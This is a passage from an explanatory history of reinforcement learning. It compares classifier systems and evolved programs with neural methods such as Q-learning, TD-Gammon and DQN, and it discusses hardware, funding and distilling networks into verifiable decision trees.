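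NUDGE, which Quentin Delfosse and colleagues introduced in 2023, first trains an ordinary neural network to play the game. It uses that network to guide the search for promising logic rules, then adjusts the rules' weights by gradient descent. Delfosse and colleagues reported that the resulting policies outscored purely neural ones on their test games and adapted well when the starting positions or the number of objects changed. Adapting to such changes is an old strength of relational learning, but NUDGE also keeps that approach's old weakness, since it works from a list of objects and needs relations such as "close" to build its rules. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) also combines neural training with logic, and aims to produce policies that people can edit as well as read.

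NUDGE uses its network to help find the rules that choose the actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) instead leaves the choice of actions to the trained agent and learns logic rules that approximate its behaviour. It also proposes measures for these rules, such as activation rate, which is how often a rule contributes to a decision. A developer could calculate this rate at several points during training to follow how the agent's policy changes, as far as the rules approximate it accurately.

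## What could neural networks do that rule learners could not?

Neural networks could build their own features from simple inputs, and by 2013 from the pixels of a video game. Fuzzy and logic-based learners needed a person to supply their labels or relations, and classifier systems worked best when each input already had a clear meaning. The mathematical theory that reinforcement learning gained in the late 1980s helped neural networks but didn't depend on them, and rule learners adopted it too.

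### Watkins and the 1962 book

In 1987 Christopher Watkins, who invented Q-learning, was working on expert systems and decision trees at a Philips laboratory in England, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, a short history on his website. He had left Cambridge without finishing his PhD. At a workshop in California he interrupted a talk to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. Richard Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including one from 1983 on a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm worked, but it seemed unconnected to any existing theory, "like a new small island".

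Watkins found the theory of dynamic programming in his company's library, in a 1962 book by Bellman and Dreyfus. Dynamic programming calculates the best policy from the values of the states that each action can lead to. It requires complete knowledge of the task, including the probability of every move from one state to another. Watkins wondered what an animal could learn in such a task if it lacked that knowledge and saw only one state at a time.

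Suppose that turning left at a junction brings the delivery robot to a place worth 1 four times out of five, and otherwise to a dead end worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, someone who knows these odds can calculate the value of turning left:

0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72

A robot that doesn't know the odds can use 0.9 as its target after a lucky turn and 0 after an unlucky one, and move its estimate a small step towards the target each time. The estimate settles near 0.72. In his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), Watkins called this approach incremental dynamic programming. He also sketched a proof that Q-learning converges. Peter Dayan noticed that the sketch did not prove convergence with probability 1, and he and Watkins published a corrected proof in 1992.

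Q-learning belongs to a family that Sutton had named temporal-difference methods, which learn from the difference between successive predictions. Barto, Sutton and Watkins listed Holland's bucket brigade as a related method in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore also noted that the bucket brigade closely resembles Q-learning, in the *Classifier Systems* section of their 1996 survey of the field.

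### Q-learning and the bucket brigade, term by term

The resemblance is easiest to see when both updates have the same form. Q-learning uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In the bucket brigade, a rule's bid is a fixed fraction of its strength, so it changes like this:

bid ← bid + β × specificity × [r + next winner's bid − bid]

| | Q-learning | Bucket brigade |
|---|---|---|
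| What it estimates | the value of one action in one state | the value of a rule, which may cover many states |
| Step size | α | β × specificity |
| Reward | r | r |
| Discount | γ | none |
| Value passed back | that of the best next action | the bid of whichever rule wins next |

The last row explains part of the trouble with long chains. Whenever the lottery picks a poor rule, the bucket brigade passes back that rule's low bid, and the losses multiply along the chain. Q-learning passes back the value of the best action, no matter how often the learner tries other actions.

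Watkins's method, in the first row, kept a separate number for every action in every state. In Grefenstette's board game, a table would have given the shared last move a separate value in each position, so the decoy could not have benefited from the sharing. But this protection comes from the table, and an overgeneral rule updated by Q-learning would still combine the values of the two positions.

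Q-learning did not require a neural network. Cliff and Ross described the learning technique in ZCS as comparable to Q-learning, and XCS used the Q-learning target itself. The convergence proof for Q-learning applies to a table and requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. It doesn't cover a changing population of rules or a multilayer network. Tesauro (1992) reviewed the related theory of temporal-difference learning in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* and found convergence proofs only for linear networks, and then only under restrictive conditions on the inputs.

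### Small corrections and discrete jumps

Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, distinguished temporal from structural credit assignment. Q-learning and the bucket brigade address the temporal problem. Structural credit assignment means working out which parts of the learner should change. Classifier systems do this mostly with a genetic algorithm that produces new conditions, whereas neural networks use the gradient.

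The gradient of a prediction measures how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. Tesauro's network used a method called TD(λ), which Sutton had proposed in 1988:

change in weights = α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇Pₖ

Here Pₜ is the prediction at step t, ∇Pₖ is the gradient of the prediction at an earlier step k, and the sum runs over all steps so far. With λ (lambda) at 0.7, a position five moves back gets about 17 per cent as much correction as the current one. One prediction error therefore corrects the predictions for many earlier positions at once, whereas the bucket brigade moves credit back only one rule at a time.

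Suppose a network gives White a 50 per cent chance of winning, then 60 per cent after the next move. The error is 0.1. One hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, has an activity of 0.6 and is connected to the output by a weight of 0.5. If the learning rate α is 0.1, and we ignore earlier positions, the output weight rises by 0.0015. A weight from an active input to the hidden unit rises by 0.0003, because a higher weight would have brought the first prediction slightly closer to the second. The same error is used to calculate a separate correction for every other weight. Over millions of moves, these corrections can turn a random hidden unit into one that detects something useful.

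A learner can change a rule's condition only by replacing whole symbols, not by adjusting a number slightly. Changing "1## → left" to "1#1 → left", for example, makes the rule match a different set of situations. With twenty sensors, a condition has 40 possible one-symbol changes and 760 two-symbol changes. A bad outcome shows that a rule is wrong, but not which symbol to replace, so the genetic algorithm has to try changes and use later rewards to select among them. XCS's accuracy score makes that selection more reliable, but new candidates still come from crossover and random mutation.

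Gradient descent has weaknesses that discrete search may avoid. It can settle on a set of weights that no small change improves, even if a much better set exists. Since different situations share the same weights, correcting the prediction for one can spoil the prediction for another. Tesauro warned that the method might fail for such reasons, and chose backgammon partly to test whether it would.

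### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, far too many to store in a table. Searching ahead is also hard, because each of the 21 possible dice rolls allows about 20 moves, which gives several hundred continuations per turn. Tesauro's network, the basis of the program TD-Gammon, estimated each side's chances of winning from a position without searching ahead, and the program played whichever move led to the best estimate. The network learned by playing both sides of every game, starting from random weights.

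In the first experiments, the network received only a plain description of the board. For each of the 24 points and each colour, four inputs recorded the number of pieces there. Six more inputs covered pieces on the bar, pieces off the board and whose turn it was, for a total of 198. The largest version had 40 hidden units and roughly 8,000 weights. Tesauro expected little from it because two random players can take thousands of moves to finish a game that competent players finish in 50 or 60, so the network seemed unlikely to learn much from the reward at the end.

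After 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation, the network beat Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, in about two-thirds of their games. Tesauro compared it with a network of the same design that learned from expert moves, and with his earlier program Neurogammon, which had won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

| Network | What it learned from | Wins against Gammontool |
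|---|---|---|
| Untrained | nothing | about 1% |
| Plain board, expert training | over 15,000 positions with an expert's moves | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | expert moves and hand-made features | 65% |
| Plain board, self-play | 200,000 games | 66.2% |
| Hand-made features, self-play | over 300,000 games | 73% |

The self-taught network, given only the plain board position, won half of its 10,000 games against Neurogammon, which had hand-made features. It had therefore made up for the lack of such features by finding its own. Arthur Samuel had wanted his checkers program to do the same in the 1950s, but he was disappointed.

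Tesauro could recognise some of the features. One hidden unit responded to Black's lead in the race to get all the pieces home. Its weights on Black's pieces changed steadily along the board, so it roughly added up how far each piece still had to go. Another responded to Black's chances of a successful attack. Holland's notation of 0, 1 and # cannot compactly express a total like the race lead, because a huge number of arrangements produce the same total. A rule could use the total as an input only if someone first thought to include it.

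Hand-made features still helped. The last row of the table comes from a shorter conference paper with the same title, in which Tesauro gave the network all of Neurogammon's features. The network beat Neurogammon in nearly 60 per cent of their games. But it also had 80 hidden units instead of 40 and played more games, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to the features.

Later versions kept the features and came close to the best human players. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported these results:

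| Version | Opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | three top players, including two former world champions | 51 | lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | several top players | 38 | lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | lost by 1 point |

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 of TD-Gammon also searched a little way ahead. Luck with the dice matters a good deal in matches this short, but experts who studied the program's moves were equally impressed. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, rated its judgement of positions well above his own. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a single piece to a risky but promising spot. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, and within a few years the old one almost disappeared from tournaments.

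Shared weights probably helped TD-Gammon choose good moves. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the best moves often differ by much less. But the moves available on any turn lead to similar positions, and the network evaluates them all with the same weights, so its errors are about the same for each and it still ranks them correctly. In a population of rules, two similar positions can fall under different rules, whose errors may be unrelated.

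None of the opponents in these tests learned by Holland's methods, so TD-Gammon's record doesn't show how a rule learner would have done. Backgammon was also a relatively easy game for a program to learn. The dice forced the program to explore and ensured that games eventually ended, and small changes on the board usually changed the odds of winning only slightly. Even simple hill-climbing, which keeps a random change if it seems to help, later produced a respectable backgammon player.

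Early attempts to apply the backgammon approach to chess, Go and checkers were less successful. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that many researchers came to believe the approach only worked in backgammon. Theorists had also shown that Q-learning could diverge when combined with a nonlinear network, meaning that its estimates could grow without settling. Most of the field turned to linear methods, which had better guarantees of convergence but usually depended on hand-made features.

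### Learning from the screen

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind returned to neural networks with the deep Q-network, or DQN. It learned to play Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s using only the screen image, the score and a list of available joystick actions. In 2013 it outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The team published results for 49 games in 2015.

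DQN shrinks each picture to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four so that the input shows movement. The network outputs a Q-value for each action. After the early phase of training, the program picks a random action 10 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

**Convolution** lets the network apply what it learns in one part of the screen to the rest. The 2015 network has about 1.7 million weights. Its first layer has 32 filters, each with 256 weights that cover a patch of 8 × 8 pixels in all four pictures. The network applies every filter at 400 positions, so a filter that learns to respond to a moving ball in one corner will respond to the ball everywhere else. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

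**Experience replay** stores past experience and trains on it out of order. DQN stores its experience of the last million frames and learns from 32 random samples at a time. This helps because successive frames are nearly identical and the learner's current policy affects what it sees next. If it mostly moves left, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and a network trained only on that may forget what it learned about the rest. Stein and colleagues later tried experience replay with XCS.

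**A target network** stops DQN from chasing its own predictions. Suppose the network estimates a state at 10 and the target, calculated from the next state, is 11. An update raises the estimate by 0.1. But the next state looks much the same, so the shared weights may raise its value by 0.15. With the 2015 discount factor of 0.99, the target then rises by almost 0.15, and the gap is wider than before. DQN therefore calculates its targets with an old copy of the network, which stays fixed for many updates:

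error = r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The target now stays at 11 while the estimate catches up. Every so often, the program replaces the old copy with the current network.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reported that DQN beat the best existing methods on 43 of the 49 games. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. On 29 games, DQN reached at least 75 per cent of a professional tester's score, with both scores measured from the level of random play. The paper counts this as human level or above, but later accounts can make the result sound stronger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, reports that DQN exceeded human performance on 29 games.

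Removing replay, the target network or the convolutional layers made DQN's results worse. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, described the damage from removing replay as severe. They also reported that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would destroy the bricks from behind. It did badly at Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and the player has to plan far ahead.

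### A rule for a video-game screen

Holland's notation can't cope with inputs like these. DQN's input contains four pictures of 84 × 84 pixels, and each pixel's brightness takes 8 bits. A rule with one symbol per bit would therefore need

4 × 84 × 84 × 8 = 225,792 symbols

Good rules of this kind are hard to find, even though they are easy to store. There are 3²²⁵⁷⁹² possible conditions, a number with more than 107,000 digits. Even if a condition fixes only ten symbols and leaves the rest as #, there are about 10⁵⁰ to choose from, and most would depend on ten scattered bits that have little to do with the game.

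Individual bits are also a poor basis for rules. Brightness levels of 127 and 128 look the same to a person, but in binary they are 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in every position. Rules that use ranges, such as "brightness between 100 and 150", solve this problem, but they still refer to fixed places on the screen. A rule that recognises a ball in one place fails when the ball has moved a few pixels, so the learner would have to discover a separate rule for each place.

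A designer could write a program that finds the ball and the paddle and passes their positions to the rules. A rule such as "if the ball is left of the paddle, move left" would then be short and easy to read. But the designer would have to know which objects matter and repeat the work for other games. DQN's convolutional layers learned from the score which visual features to detect.

This argument applies to flat rules over pixels but not to every alternative to gradient descent, since researchers later evolved programs that rivalled DQN using the same screen images as input.

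### Why the drawbacks mattered less

DQN needed a lot of practice. It trained for 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of continuous play, while the human tester practiced for about two hours. It could also be unstable. During training, Mnih and colleagues treated every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, which kept learning steady but prevented DQN from distinguishing a large reward from a small one. They chose its settings through an informal search on five of the games.

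Rule learners such as ZCS, XCS and PPL-ST had much the same problems as neural networks. The networks' need for data also mattered little in games, because a simulator could generate as much data as computing time allowed. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that this would not hold in areas such as financial trading, where historical data are limited.

Opacity was the one drawback of neural networks that rules clearly avoided, at least when there were few rules. Tesauro could interpret some of the hidden units in a network with 8,000 weights. Mnih and colleagues mostly studied their network, DQN, from the outside because it had 1.7 million. They plotted which screens it treated as similar, and showed that its predicted score in Breakout rose just before the ball broke through the wall. These analyses help explain what DQN had learned, but they fall far short of letting someone work through a decision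 by hand.

Opacity was almost no disadvantage in these experiments. A bad move in Breakout harms nobody, and the score directly measures how well a program plays. Researchers compared their methods by score, so they had little use for a readable policy that lost the game. They also had no readable policy that played about as well from raw pixels.

Neural networks have since gone much further. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 system that succeeded on 57 Atari games and used a controller to adjust how it learned each one. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, whose networks can have hundreds of billions of weights.

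## How much did community, hardware and money matter?

Neural networks had technical advantages, but a few classifier systems and evolved programs performed about as well. If those results hold up, neural networks probably won partly for other reasons, such as which researchers read each other's work, which chips they could buy and who funded their research.

### A logic puzzle and a backgammon player

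The earliest such result was NEWBOOLE's win on the multiplexer puzzle over a neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. Bonelli, Parodi and colleagues (*Newboole*, 1990) wanted to counter most machine-learning researchers' view that learners based on genetic algorithms were slow.

However, as Bull explains, NEWBOOLE received the correct answer after every attempt rather than learning by trial and error. It then rewarded all the matching rules that had recommended that answer, including those it had not followed. Backpropagation also needs the correct answers, so the comparison was fair. But the 6-bit puzzle is easier than it looks. XCS can answer it perfectly without a genetic algorithm, using a fixed set of random rules no larger than its usual population.

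A second challenge concerned TD-Gammon. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that the game itself deserved much of the credit for the program's success. They took a network much like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, and trained it without gradients or temporal differences. They set every weight to zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and had the two networks play each other. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion slightly towards it:

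new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

The small step protected a good champion from a lucky novice. As the champion improved, the researchers required challengers to win more games, up to seven out of eight. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The researchers' best networks won about 45 per cent.

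Pollack and Blair argued that backgammon suits learners unusually well. While the two sides' pieces can still hit each other, each side's chance of winning usually stays between about 15 and 85 per cent, so the next move can nearly always improve or worsen those chances. In many other tasks, an early blunder puts the reward out of reach and the learner gets nothing from the rest of the run.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) replied that the two methods differed widely in performance. His 1992 network with 20 hidden units won nearly 56 per cent of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41 per cent. The weights in this second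 network were still tiny when it stopped improving. With weights that small, the hidden units respond almost linearly, so the network computes little more than one weighted sum.

Tesauro wondered whether several thousand weights were too many to improve by random mutation. They probably aren't, given enough computing power. In 2017 Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber evolved networks with more than four million weights that played Atari games well. The dispute suggests that some of TD-Gammon's success came from the choice of game, and that gradients still made a large difference. Everyone in it used neural networks, so it provides no evidence about how rules would have done.

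### How tangled program graphs work

A better test came from Dalhousie University in Canada. In *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, Kelly and Heywood (2017) evolved policies they called tangled program graphs, each made of short programs, and compared them with DQN on Atari games.

Each program is a list of at most 96 simple instructions. An instruction can add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers, take a logarithm, exponential or cosine, or flip a number's sign if it is smaller than another. The numbers come from the screen or from the program's eight memory slots. The final result is the program's bid, and each program has one action attached.

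Programs work in teams. Suppose a team has three programs whose actions are "left", "fire" and "right". On one screen they bid 0.7, 2.1 and −0.4, so the team fires because that program bid highest. The bids will be different on the next screen, so another program may win.

At first, every policy is a single team of a few programs. Policies become graphs because a mutation can replace a program's joystick action with a pointer to another team. *Emergent Policy Discovery for Visual Reinforcement Learning through Tangled Program Graphs* (Kelly, Smith and Heywood, 2019) illustrates this with three one-team policies, A, B and C. A mutation makes one of B's programs point to C. Whenever that program wins the bidding in B, the programs in C bid based on the same screen, and the winner there determines the move. C is now part of B's policy instead of a separate one, so only two policies remain. Later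 mutations can link them to more teams or break existing links.

A decision always ends because the system never visits the same team twice while making it, and every team must keep at least one program with a joystick action.

In each generation the system deletes the worse half of the policies and replaces them with mutated copies of the survivors. The survivors also stay in the population, so a larger policy lasts only if it scores at least as well as its simpler competitors. In a control run that used random scores instead of game scores, the policies did not grow.

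Kelly and colleagues took one part of this design from classifier systems, the separation of when to act from what to do. A rule in Holland's system bids the same amount in every situation it matches until its strength changes, whereas these programs calculate a new bid from every screen. No program passes credit to another, and none has a score of its own. The system scores only whole policies, by the points they earn in the game, as De Jong's group in Pittsburgh did with whole rule sets. Kelly and Heywood (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning in Atari Video Games with Emergent Tangled Program Graphs*, explain that if all the programs competed individually, some would bid high on every screen and disrupt the others. Strong overgeneral rules caused much the same problem in Holland's system, and scoring whole policies removes the reward for bidding this way.

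### Scores and costs

The programs received a simpler input than DQN. Kelly and Heywood divided the screen into 42 × 32 tiles and used one number per tile to record which of eight colours appeared in it. This produced 1,344 numbers, compared with 28,224 for DQN's four grey pictures. But they simplified the screen in the same way for every game, and did not give the programs the locations of the ball or the enemies.

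The first experiments covered the 20 games on which DQN had fallen short of human level. The evolved policies scored higher than DQN on 15 of them, lower on four and the same on one. On seven they also beat the human tester. These are some of the average scores:

| Game | DQN | Evolved programs | Human tester | Instructions per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 328 | 8,144 | 4,335 | 382 |
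| Centipede | 8,309 | 34,732 | 11,963 | 516 |
| Battle Zone | 26,300 | 47,233 | 37,800 | 123 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 5,156 | 15,693 | 1,036 |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 1,368 | 20,182 | 392 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 4,367 | 55 |

Some of the 15 wins were narrow. In Alien, for example, the evolved policy led by 3,383 to 3,069, but both methods' scores varied by more than a thousand points from one play of the game to the next.

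The choice of games also favours the challenger, because any decent method will look good on games that DQN played badly. HyperNEAT, an earlier method that evolves neural networks, outscored DQN on nine of the 19 games in this set for which both have a score. *Emergent Solutions to High-Dimensional Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Kelly and Heywood, 2018) made a fairer comparison by extending the work to all 49 games. Kelly and Heywood entered it for the "Humies", a prize for evolutionary computing that competes with human work, and reported results statistically equivalent to those of DQN and several improved versions of it. One evolved policy could also play five different games and beat DQN networks trained separately on each. Kelly and colleagues also describe later results on ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game in which the player sees much less of the surroundings, as competitive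 with deep learning.

The evolved policies needed very little computation to run. They averaged between 116 and 1,036 instructions per decision, excluding Montezuma's Revenge, where they never scored. DQN uses all of its weights for every decision, many of them repeatedly, which takes millions of calculations. The programs need far fewer because only the teams on the path to an action run. They also ignore much of the screen. The Battle Zone policy had just four teams, read 11 per cent of the tiles and made little use of the game's radar display, but it still beat the human tester.

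Training was less cheap, at least in practice games. The system began with 360 teams and tested each new policy in at least five games of up to 18,000 frames. If it replaced 180 policies and every game ran to full length, a single generation would take

180 × 5 × 18,000 = 16.2 million frames

DQN trained on a total of 50 million frames for each game, while the evolutionary runs lasted for hundreds of generations, sometimes more than a thousand. Even though many games ended early, the evolved programs very likely needed much more practice than DQN. The equipment was modest, with each run using one processor core for at most two weeks. All 100 runs together took less than four years of processor time.

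By 2018, a method without a neural network could learn from the screen about as well as the 2015 breakthrough had. It is harder to say whether this was a win for readable policies. Anyone can work through the instructions in a policy made of short programs, but the one for Ms. Pac-Man had 111 teams of programs, which is a lot to read.

### Separate communities

Researchers on classifier systems mostly presented their work at genetic algorithm conferences and later at their own workshops, while researchers on Q-learning and neural networks met elsewhere. This separation seems to have slowed work on classifier systems. Wilson did not adopt a discount factor until his 1994 system, ZCS, though discounting had long been part of dynamic programming and Sutton and Barto had published work on temporal-difference learning in 1981.

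The main surveys of reinforcement learning also gave evolutionary methods little space. In their 1996 survey, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore distinguished two strategies: searching directly among behaviours, as genetic algorithms do, and estimating the value of actions. They wrote almost entirely about the second because it exploits the special structure of reinforcement-learning problems, though they added that it was not yet clear which strategy was best in which circumstances. Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook set evolutionary methods aside because they don't learn from individual interactions with the environment. A student who relied on these two works would have learned far more about Q-learning than about evolving rule sets, though the 1996 survey did include a section on classifier systems.

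Mainstream researchers had plenty of other chances to notice these methods. NEWBOOLE appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Pollack and Blair published in the journal *Machine Learning* and thanked Kaelbling, Littman and Sutton for comments. Kaelbling was also one of the editors who handled Tesauro's reply there. *Emergent Tangled Program Graphs in Multi-Task Learning* (Kelly and Heywood, 2018), a summary of the Atari work, reached a large general AI conference through a track for the best papers from more specialised meetings, but most mainstream researchers preferred to improve DQN.

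Holland's designs were also hard for outsiders to copy. Bull notes that Holland's papers of 1985 and 1986 differed even on whether every rule that had posted a message should share the external reward, a basic detail of the bucket brigade. In 1991 Peter Frey and David Slate tried a simplified classifier system on letter recognition and struggled to balance its taxes on rules against its adjustments to their bids. They redesigned the scoring mainly to make the settings easier to find. The Q-learning update rule, by comparison, fits on one line. The complexity had a technical source, but it was partly a social problem too, because newcomers avoid methods they can't get to work.

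### Chips, software and money

A graphics processor, or GPU, applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. This suits a neural network, in which every layer is mostly one large matrix multiplication. Evolved programs like Kelly and Heywood's are poorly suited to GPUs because each instruction may depend on the one before, and the winning bid determines which team runs next, so two screens can require completely different code. Kelly and Heywood presented not needing GPUs as an advantage, which it is for someone with a laptop. But a team with a hundred GPUs could use them to train a much bigger network with nearly the same code, while the GPUs would have been of little use for tangled program graphs.

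Some parts of rule-based learning can run on parallel hardware. Robertson ran a classifier system on the Connection Machine in the 1980s, and an evolutionary system can test each candidate policy on a different processor. Kelly and Heywood's code did not split a run across processors, and they used their cluster only to carry out separate runs at the same time.

Shared software gave neural networks another advantage. Packages such as Theano and Torch calculated gradients automatically and ran on GPUs, so a researcher could try a new network design without deriving its updates by hand. Researchers who evolved programs also tested on the Arcade Learning Environment, a free Atari simulator, but they had no equivalent of Theano or Torch with a comparable number of users.

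Companies took an interest in neural game players early. Pollack and Blair mention that IBM kept TD-Gammon's weights as a trade secret and used them only to help sell its OS/2 operating system. Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million in January 2014, weeks after the first DQN paper. By contrast, Kelly had a graduate scholarship from the province of Nova Scotia, and Heywood had a Canadian research grant. Neural networks had far more money behind them, but most of it arrived after they had produced striking results, and Tesauro trained his 1992 network on a single workstation.

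### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks are her main example. The essential methods existed by the 1980s, but networks took over only after researchers began training them on GPUs, which were developed for video games. She describes an image-recognition system that needed 16,000 CPU cores in 2012. A year later, another group did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

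Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) offers a different explanation. He argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. In his view, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

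If Hooker's account applies here, rules and evolved programs should have kept up with neural networks on ordinary processors and fallen behind once GPUs arrived. The Atari results fit this well, because evolved programs on single cores matched DQN. The earlier history fits much worse. Interest in classifier systems had already collapsed by the early 1990s, long before anyone trained networks on GPUs, and TD-Gammon succeeded on the same kind of machine everyone else had. ZCS failed in a corridor of 14 cells, a task so small that faster hardware would not have helped.

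Sutton's account predicts that learners will lose if they depend on people to describe the task. This fits fuzzy learners, which needed hand-made labels, and relational learners, which needed hand-made relations. It fits Holland's systems less easily. They started from random rules and combined search with learning, so they seem to be the sort of general method that Sutton recommends. Sutton's account explains their defeat only if they improved less with extra computation than neural networks did.

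There is some evidence that they were. Tesauro tested three sizes of his 1992 network against Pubeval, and Pollack and Blair quote the number of games he trained each one on:

| Hidden units | Training games | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 55.7% |
| 40 | 200,000 | 60.2% |

Each time Tesauro doubled the size of the network and the amount of training, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. Three networks are a small sample, but deep learning later followed the same pattern on a far larger scale. XCS did not benefit from extra training in this way. When Stein and colleagues had it replay stored experience on multi-step tasks, the extra updates strengthened its overgeneral rules.

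The technical explanation is stronger for classifier systems. They had trouble with small tasks that any computer of the time could handle, and more computation didn't reliably help. Community, hardware and money probably mattered more after 2015, when tangled program graphs, which had matched DQN, attracted a tiny share of the attention and funding that went to improving neural networks. It is unclear whether more investment would have made them much better. Their policy for Ms. Pac-Man scored more than twice as high as DQN but only a third as high as the human tester, and a two-week run on one processor core reveals little about how the method would perform with a thousand times as much computing.

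## Can readable policies match neural networks today?

Readable policies can match neural networks on simple tasks, but usually only after a neural network has learned the task. Researchers train the network and distil it into a decision tree or a short program, which then chooses the actions. On harder tasks, such as controlling simulated robots with many joints, readable policies tend to score lower or grow too large to read.

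### Copying a network into a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a prominent version of this recipe. The paper starts from the idea that networks outperform simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't express good policies. If so, training a tree to copy a network may produce a policy that training the tree on reward alone would not. The paper's results on the cart-pole task fit this idea. A tree with a single yes-or-no question, copied from a network, scored 200 out of 200, while an earlier method that trains a tree from reward scored 104 after 200,000 practice runs.

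In VIPER the network is the teacher and the tree is the student. One round goes like this:

1. Run a policy and record the states it visits. The first round uses the teacher, and later rounds use the latest student.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, favouring states with a high weight.
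4. Fit a new tree to the training set, using a standard algorithm for labelled data.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree. Recording the student's own states matters because the student makes mistakes the teacher doesn't and ends up in situations the teacher never visits. Without examples from those situations, the student would have no guidance on how to recover.

The weight of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions, according to the teacher's value estimates:

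weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the pole is almost upright, and pushing left has a value of 100 and pushing right has a value of 99. The weight is the difference, 1, which is small because either push will do. If the pole is about to fall, the values might be 90 and 5, which gives a weight of 85. The second state is then 85 times as likely to enter the training set, so more of the tree's questions deal with states where the wrong push does the most harm.

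Bastani and colleagues give an example in which how often a student agrees with its teacher is a misleading measure of how well it performs. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect the full reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turning, but earns nothing. One that always goes right earns nearly the full reward at the other end, even though it agrees with the teacher almost nowhere.

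The weights also make the trees smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same kind of imitation without weights needed 7,967. But 769 nodes is still a lot to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can list the rules behind any decision in a deep VIPER tree, but a person can't work through them, so such trees fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

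### What the trees made provable

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. Their clearest result is for a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played this game perfectly in tests.

Each path through such a tree is a short list of linear inequalities, such as "the ball is right of 12 and the paddle is left of 10", and the ball's motion between bounces is also linear. The tree and the motion can therefore be combined into one large logical formula. A program called a solver can search this formula for a starting position and speed that would let the ball get past the paddle. If there is none, a paddle controlled by the tree can never lose.

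The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues examined the failure, found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top of the tree to override it. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the fault. After either repair, the solver proved that the tree never loses, provided that the ball starts in the upper half of the box and doesn't move too slowly up or down. Each check took about five seconds.

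In this case, a solver found a fault that ordinary testing had missed and that nobody had noticed by reading the tree's 31 nodes. People then used the tree's structure to fix it.

The other proofs are narrower:

| Task | What Bastani and colleagues established | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | the pole stays up | first ten time steps, with simplified physics |
| Cart-pole, standing still | the pole settles upright | small starting deviations, with approximate physics |
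| Atari Pong | how far the inputs can change before the action does | five randomly chosen states |

The network and the tree copied from it both had perfect scores, since a policy only had to keep the pole from falling, but neither was stable. For the second proof, Bastani and colleagues therefore made a tree that copied a controller from classical control theory.

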